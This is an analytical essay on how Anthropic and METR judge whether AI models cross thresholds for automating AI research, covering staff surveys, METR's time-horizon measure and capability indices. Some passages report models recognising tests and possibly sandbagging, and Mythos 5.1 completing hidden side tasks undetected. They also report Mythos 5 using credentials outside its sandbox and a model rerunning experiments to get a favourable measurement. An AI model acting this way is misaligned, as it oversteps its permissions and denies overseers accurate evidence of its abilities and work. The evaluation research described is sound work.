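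A model's use can also change while its ability stays the same. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that a model roughly as capable as Mythos 5 should get the same verdict, provided somebody has checked that its being faster and half the price makes no difference. He also asks why Fable needs stricter biological filters than Opus 5 if the two are so similar. Anthropic answered that Opus 5 had weaknesses, such as spending effort on unproductive checks of its work. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic applied the stricter filters to the Opus line as well.

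Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic also judged it below CB-2. Teams used the model to produce plans in a 16-hour exercise, and graders estimated that reproducing those plans without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agrees with the verdict but wants to know what number would have changed it. He writes that "the frog continues to boil" and doubts that the method will catch a decisive change in advance. Without a stated trigger, evaluators can treat a near doubling in two months as another modest improvement.

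### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model tries its best in the tests. If it recognises a test and deliberately does badly (sandbagging), a low score is weak evidence of what it can do. In the earlier example, the test missed a dangerous ability one time in ten. If a model with that ability also hides it half the time, the test misses it 55 per cent of the time, and the chance that a model that fails the test is dangerous rises from 2.4 per cent to about 12 per cent.

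There is much more evidence that models recognise tests than that they sandbag on them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Counting such remarks probably understates how often models recognise tests. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention it. Zvi agreed with the company that this was not distorting the results much, but added "Yet," suggesting that it could later.

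Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. However, the model was among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes that finding less reassuring.

The underperformance Anthropic has documented in its biological tests has a more ordinary cause, refusal training. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse them in tests, which lowers their scores. Testers therefore use a version without this training, but even that version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

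Tests of behaviour have a similar problem. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running a model, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may be better at noticing when it is being tested, and the results are consistent with either explanation. Anthropic says that models' suspicion of being tested makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also draws on transcripts of its own staff's work with the models, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

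## Claude Opus 4.6: a staff survey in place of saturated tests

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold for automated AI research was still the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had built tests to show that its models fell short of this threshold, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the results to show that. The company therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

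### Tests that could no longer rule anything out

Most of the tests had a cutoff score that any model anywhere near a researcher's level should reach. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 on a set of small research projects, where the cutoff was 0.6. In another test, the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its speedup with the standard one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its current tools were limiting the model's performance.

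High scores didn't show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, because the tests consisted of well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, and much of that job is less clearly defined. Anthropic said it might build longer tasks but might also have to rely more on expert judgement, as it already did for biological weapons.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked its staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would more likely than not make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely and three said it was likely. The other two thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

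Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The company had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that a model had crossed the threshold, though it expected such a model to get many.

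The staff also estimated that the model made them 30 to 700 per cent more productive, with a median of 100 per cent, or twice as productive. Some said Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job and, with some guidance, sometimes finished a week's work in under a day. But it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to change a plan when it learned something new.

Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, who reported larger gains. This time Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that both choices have drawbacks, since heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate and light users may not know what the model can do.

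Anthropic called its case more tenuous than for any previous model. As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, which the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The required security standard was already in place. Zvi agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6, but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and unlikely to get the right answer reliably for later models.

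### METR's objections

METR examined the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026. One of the review's more serious objections is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would therefore have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 1 per cent.

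METR considered the sample size a lesser problem, but it limits what even a unanimous answer can show. If Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and all had said no, up to about 17 per cent of the staff could still disagree, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The survey's framing may also have nudged people towards answering no. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants that it was a main input to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but following up this way could correct errors in only one direction, because nobody asked the eleven who said "unlikely" whether they had imagined too high a threshold.

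One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR's more accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

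METR's objection to the overall argument would apply even to a perfect survey, because AI could make progress dramatically faster without fully automating research. This could happen if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic had some separate evidence on speed, and its best estimate, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady over the past year.

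METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through automated research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

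This distinction matters because Anthropic had to decide in February, without months of public use to draw on. A company never has that evidence for a model it uses only internally. A correct verdict also doesn't show that the method works, since the same survey might well have led to the same verdict for a model somewhat over the threshold. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

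### Why impressions mislead about gradual change

People who use every new model tend to judge it against the last one. Anthropic warned that this could create a "frog-boiling effect" in one of its biology tests, in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold, and it declined to treat that test as strong evidence for ruling out a crossing. Its staff survey is open to the same objection. No participant rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the one before, but steady progress would produce the same ratings whether or not the model had crossed a threshold.

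In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, whose gains it judged to be above the previous trend. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so with three months of work on scaffolding. Five of the 18 therefore gave one of these answers, compared with five of 16 who initially did so for Opus 4.6. The samples are too small to show much, but the share did not rise with a clearly better model.

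A shift in expectations could explain this. As staff hand routine tasks to the model, they are left mostly with tasks it can't do, and may naturally start to think of those as the job. They may then keep giving the same answer when asked whether the model could replace a person, even as it takes on more of their work.

Users also change what they work on. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week. If the dashboard isn't very important, they would never have made it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value, depending on the wording of the question.

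Staff may underestimate how much a model has improved because they have got used to it. They may also overestimate how much it helps them because they compare their new tasks with an imagined version of the same work done by hand.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR tested people's sense of their own speed in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects in advance, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, so they got the direction of the effect wrong and were off by about 40 percentage points.

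The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers used tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People may still misjudge AI's effect on their work as the developers did, although that error came partly from inexperience with AI, which is less of a problem at Anthropic. Hindsight may not correct such errors. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial. Most respondents did different work from the developers, so both results could be right.

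METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Neither result ruled out a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

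Gradual improvement had thus made the experiment unreliable, as well as the impressions it was meant to check. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, and the tasks missing from the experiment are those where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence of this. AI saved about 6 per cent of the time overall but 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain, which suggests that their predictions were somewhat informative even if the amounts were wrong.

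### From twofold to twelvefold

Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity gains from AI have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected these figures from informal Slack polls and interviews.

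In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes between several meanings of "four times as productive". It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI helps the company as much as if everyone thought, coded and held meetings four times as fast, which he calls "serial labor acceleration". The second is much harder to achieve, because last week's work included tasks that people chose because AI was good at them. He guessed about 1.55 for Mythos Preview, and complained that Anthropic had published neither the survey question nor how long people spent answering it.

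Measures of output need similar care. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic formula to estimate the effect on research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their overall output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same result. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial, a more detailed version of the calculation gives a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa thinks about 2.5 is reasonable, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

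Large self-reported gains are also hard to confirm. In METR's survey of 349 workers, seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Individual productivity and the pace of progress

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not be enough to work out the pace of AI progress. Progress also depends on computing power for testing ideas and on larger training runs, and neither increases just because staff work faster.

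Greenblatt's rough model includes both effects. He multiplies labour speed to the power of 0.55 by experimental compute to the power of 0.45, and assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from this kind of research. If employees work four times as fast with the same compute, research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. Overall progress then speeds up by 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or about 1.8 times. To double the pace of overall progress, employees would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

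The exponent on labour is a guess, and Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to Anthropic's self-reports, as if they measured the speed of all work.

| Model | Self-reported productivity | Pace if exponent is 0.3 | Pace if exponent is 0.55 | Pace if exponent is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2× | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| Mythos Preview | 4× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.1× |
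| Mythos 5 | about 6× | 1.5× | 2.1× | 2.7× |
| Internal model, autumn 2026 | about 12× | 1.7× | 2.9× | 4.1× |

Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the pace. Depending on the exponent, the uplift staff reported could have been enough for that with Mythos Preview in spring, or still too small with the internal model in autumn. Anthropic's own estimate of the uplift needed was higher than any of these exponents imply. It wrote in April that doubling the pace through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe if the survey measured real labour speed. If it mostly measured staff mood, he accepts the estimate but wants Anthropic to say so.

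A capability index gives a more direct measure. METR used one in November to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That is well below the 2.9 that the middle column gives for twelvefold productivity. The two figures don't quite contradict each other, because METR's estimate covers a whole year and staff reported much smaller gains for most of it.

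But the people who discounted the self-reports most heavily were also wrong. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The staff probably gave numbers that were too high, but they were right that something was changing quickly. I would treat a sharp rise in self-reports as a reason to investigate, and give little weight to the exact number.

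### The case for judgement

Anthropic defends relying on staff judgement by arguing that people who work with a model every day see failures that its tests miss. It gave this as the main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, even though the model beat top human performance on all its automated research tasks.

The company published some examples. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial with several factual errors, and the user kept finding more after asking it to check its facts. Another user asked whether Anthropic's interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident but contradictory explanations, though a single test call would have settled the question. In a third, the model finished speeding up some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a favorable measurement by chance.

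No score on a well-defined task would have revealed these habits, which matter a great deal in a researcher. Staff can also check claims of success. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some people at Anthropic said it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company looked into each case, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or that the model had carried out an approach a person had specified.

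This is good evidence about a level threshold that requires a model to replace people, but much weaker evidence about a rate threshold, because a model can make embarrassing mistakes and still speed up the people using it. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model could dramatically speed up research without being able to replace many senior researchers, unless it had extreme specialised skills that staff would notice. The company also admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for its judgement. Listing examples of failure doesn't solve this, since anyone could make such a list for almost any model, or for a human researcher.

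### What a better survey would contain

METR recommends that Anthropic let respondents give any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "below 1 per cent". It also wants neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each person had used the model. Anthropic notes in its report that the Opus 4.6 answers were based partly on use of earlier versions of the model.

For productivity, METR suggests asking about the value of the work instead of the time saved, for example by asking how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may give less biased answers than employees judging themselves. Greenblatt cares less about an unbiased sample than about finding people who have thought hard about what uplift means, and he would prefer a third party to run the survey in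 the same way at every company. These aims conflict with METR's wish for a larger sample, but a company could survey many employees and interview a few well-informed ones at length.

Some checks don't depend on anyone's opinion. METR proposes asking people how much money they would want in return for losing AI access for a month, then taking it away with some probability. In METR's own survey, the median participant said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep access for a month, but nobody had to pay. Another check uses logs of actual work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had an AI judge assess 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff members. It estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which it treats as a soft upper bound on their true uplift.

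To detect gradual change, a company would also have to ask the same people the same questions over time, with a fixed description of the job the model is supposed to replace. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants, who predicted that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR could compare that forecast with what they report then.

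## METR's time horizon: measuring models that outgrow the tasks

Staff surveys are hard to compare over time because people's standards shift along with the models. A fixed set of tasks doesn't have this problem, and METR has used one to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50 per cent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. By early 2026 the best models could do some of the hardest tasks METR had, and the measurements became much less precise.

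### From human hours to a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest in the suite METR used until November 2026 is fixing the controls of a wheeled robot that slips, which takes a person about 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives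 the probability p that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is equivalent to ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × (ln h − ln t), so the log-odds of success are a straight line in the logarithm of task length. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which p is 0.8, or h / 4^(1/b).

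Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80 per cent of 1-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is 1 hour.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a 4-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 4 hours. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

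### Running out of hard tasks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the fit requires tasks that the model mostly fails as well as tasks that it mostly passes. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but none took longer than about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest.

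The table shows what models with different horizons would score if all 31 long tasks took exactly 16 hours. It uses b = 0.6, which is close to the value implied by METR's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

| True 50% horizon | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 16-hour task | Expected passes out of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 72% | 33% | 10 |
| 12 hours | 82% | 46% | 14 |
| 40 hours | 90% | 63% | 20 |
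| 66 hours | 93% | 70% | 22 |

Chance alone typically changes the number of passes by two or three, so this test could hardly distinguish a model with a 40-hour time horizon from one with a 66-hour horizon.

The slope of the curve, b, adds to the uncertainty. If a model passes half of the 16-hour tasks, its horizon is 16 hours whatever the slope. But if it passes 63 per cent, METR has to extrapolate to a longer horizon. That horizon is 27 hours if b is 1, 39 hours if b is 0.6 and about 60 hours if b is 0.4. Testing the model on tasks of 40 or 80 hours would show which estimate is right.

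Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 includes 40, so the measurement could neither confirm nor exclude a crossing. Under a rule-out standard, the developer would have to apply the safeguards. A developer that waited for proof of a crossing could continue without them, possibly for a long time, because the old suite would not become more informative as models improved. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

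An alert threshold within the measurable range would help. The lower end of an interval is better supported than the upper end, so the developer could have acted once the lower end reached 5 hours. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, which would give a year's warning if the horizon doubled every four months. But if the model really was at 5 hours, acting then would also mean a year of extra safeguards.

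Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on several weeks of work, since they might have to quit their jobs. When there are few long tasks, each one also has a large effect on the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he remembered as 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

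### Telling one release from the next

Even below the ceiling, METR's intervals often extend a factor of 2 in both directions, according to its March note (METR, 2026). The time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a model released two months after another would be expected to have a horizon 1.4 times as long, well inside the older model's interval. The two intervals separate completely only when the horizons differ by more than a factor of 4, which takes about eight months at the recent pace and fourteen at the original one.

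Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, below the estimate of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Progress seemed to be accelerating on a chart of the estimates alone, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Waiting for intervals to separate is too strict a test, though, because both models attempt the same tasks. If METR has overestimated how long a task takes people, the error affects both results. Suppose one model passes 14 of the 31 long tasks and a newer one passes 20. If they had attempted different tasks, the difference could easily be chance. But if the newer model passes the same 14 tasks plus 6 more, all six differences favour it. Two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided only about 3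 per cent of the time. This comparison can show that the newer model is better, but its horizon, and so its distance from the threshold, may still be very uncertain. Lee draws the same distinction for Opus 4.6.

METR leaves many releases unmeasured. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. In 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

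### When the 50 and 80 per cent horizons disagree

Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Whether a developer saw a large advance or almost none would have depended on which success rate its threshold used.

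The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is surprisingly wide. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. In that model, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, which would give Opus 4.5 an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes.

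The fitted curve may explain part of the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. METR found that the logistic fit is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. With Opus 4.5's horizon and a slope, b, of 1, a model should fail only about one in 290 one-minute tasks. If it fails one in 30, perhaps because some tasks are faulty, b has to fall to about 0.6. That flattens the curve, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent one. METR wrote in March that, for recent models, reasonable alternative curves cut the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. If the largest corrections applied to Opus 4.5, the two horizons would be much closer together, at about 3 hours for 50 per cent and 54 minutes for 80 per cent.

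A poor fit can also lower the 50 per cent horizon. In an example from *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes but succeeded on roughly 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the curve for shorter tasks too. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

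Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This matters for a threshold based on the rate of improvement, because a model series that improves at a steady pace will seem to speed up as it passes through the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards.

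The success rate a threshold should use depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily check the result and try again may need a success rate of only 50 per cent, or less. A company that lets a model run research unattended needs a far higher one. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

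### Clean tasks and messy work

Critics also object to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry a severe penalty for a single mistake.

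METR accepts much of this. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a regular employee might do the same work much faster. It argues that the growth trend is more reliable than the absolute length of the horizons. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, though the horizons differed a lot.

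Models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on messy work, because developers can most easily use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on tasks that a computer can score. The trend would then be misleading too, whereas the doubling time would be unaffected if clean tasks overstated ability by the same factor every year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google, at 80 per cent success, and argues that the gap is growing. But he derives the benchmark horizons from capability-index scores, so some of the gap may be an error in the extrapolation.

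The objection matters less if a developer uses the horizon only to rule out a crossing. A model that fails most clean 40-hour tasks is unlikely to manage messy ones of the same length, so overestimating its ability leads to an early alarm rather than a missed crossing. But once models pass the clean tasks, the developer can no longer rule out a crossing this way and needs to test them on messy work.

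### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Others are more open-ended and call for judgement. The paper also models a capability index, so METR no longer relies on the time horizon alone to track progress.

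Some abilities are still growing exponentially on tasks with a clear right answer, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the results useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

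These ratings are probably more relevant to a threshold for automated research than another coding score, since choosing what to test is a large part of a researcher's job. But they are much coarser. A move from clearly below a bar to borderline above it shows progress but not its rate, and a model could improve for months without changing category. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

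The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but they also make the results depend more on estimates of human time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis published nine days after the update, tested how much errors in human times matter. METR's original method treats each time as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. Including the uncertainty widened the models' intervals by 14 per cent, and counting the failed attempts raised their horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

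A 40-hour threshold is therefore much more exposed to these errors than one stated as a doubling time. A stable average over several years still doesn't show that METR could quickly detect a recent change in pace. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias the public data can't rule out. Their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

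## Claude Mythos Preview: looking for a bend in a capability index

METR's fixed set of tasks became too easy for the best models. A capability index avoids this problem by merging many benchmarks into one score, so harder tests can take over from saturated ones. In April 2026 Anthropic used such an index to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. By this measure, Anthropic's models had begun to improve 1.86 to about 4.3 times as fast as before. The company's threshold for automated AI research requires the pace of progress to double. Anthropic credited the faster progress to human researchers, however, and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

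### How an index compares models that took different tests

The research group Epoch AI maintains the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. It closely resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a discrimination, α, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is:

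score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a discrimination of 0.2.

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 130) | Medium benchmark (difficulty 150) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 95% | 27% | 1% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
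| 155 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |

The same 15-point gain in ability raises the score on the medium benchmark by 61 percentage points and the score on the easy one by less than 5. Someone who looked only at the easy benchmark would think progress had stopped.

In practice, researchers know only the scores, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce those scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. If a model scores 73 per cent on the medium benchmark and 27 per cent on another with the same discrimination, the second benchmark must be 10 points harder. A model that scores 50 per cent on the harder benchmark is then 10 points ahead of a model that scores 50 per cent on the medium one, even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues had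 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from how well models do on the task.

The method does not fix the zero point or the size of a unit. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch finds that the best public score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best scores of other models rose by 6 points a year.

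A single number also hides how a model's ability varies across skills. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A company's position on the index therefore depends partly on which tests the index includes.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic built its own version, the AECI, by adding internal results to Epoch's public data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic can use it to score models it hasn't released. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with ECI scores. Outsiders also can't recalculate AECI scores.

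Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. It wrote that a different, equally reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the benchmarks its teams regularly track, which avoids picking tests to produce a particular result. But teams probably track the skills they are trying to improve, so the AECI may rise faster than overall ability.

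Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. In the table above, a model that scores 99.8 per cent on the easy benchmark has an ability of about 161, while one that scores 99 per cent has an ability of about 153. A few faulty questions could account for the whole difference. On the medium benchmark, the same change of 0.8 percentage points near 88 per cent would move the estimate by less than half a point. Anthropic estimated error bars by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and those for Mythos Preview were quite large. This method shows how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but it can't detect a bias that most of them share.

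### The slope test

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic plotted its models' AECI scores against time and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date when the trend may change slope. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic included only models that beat all its earlier models, each at its best setting.

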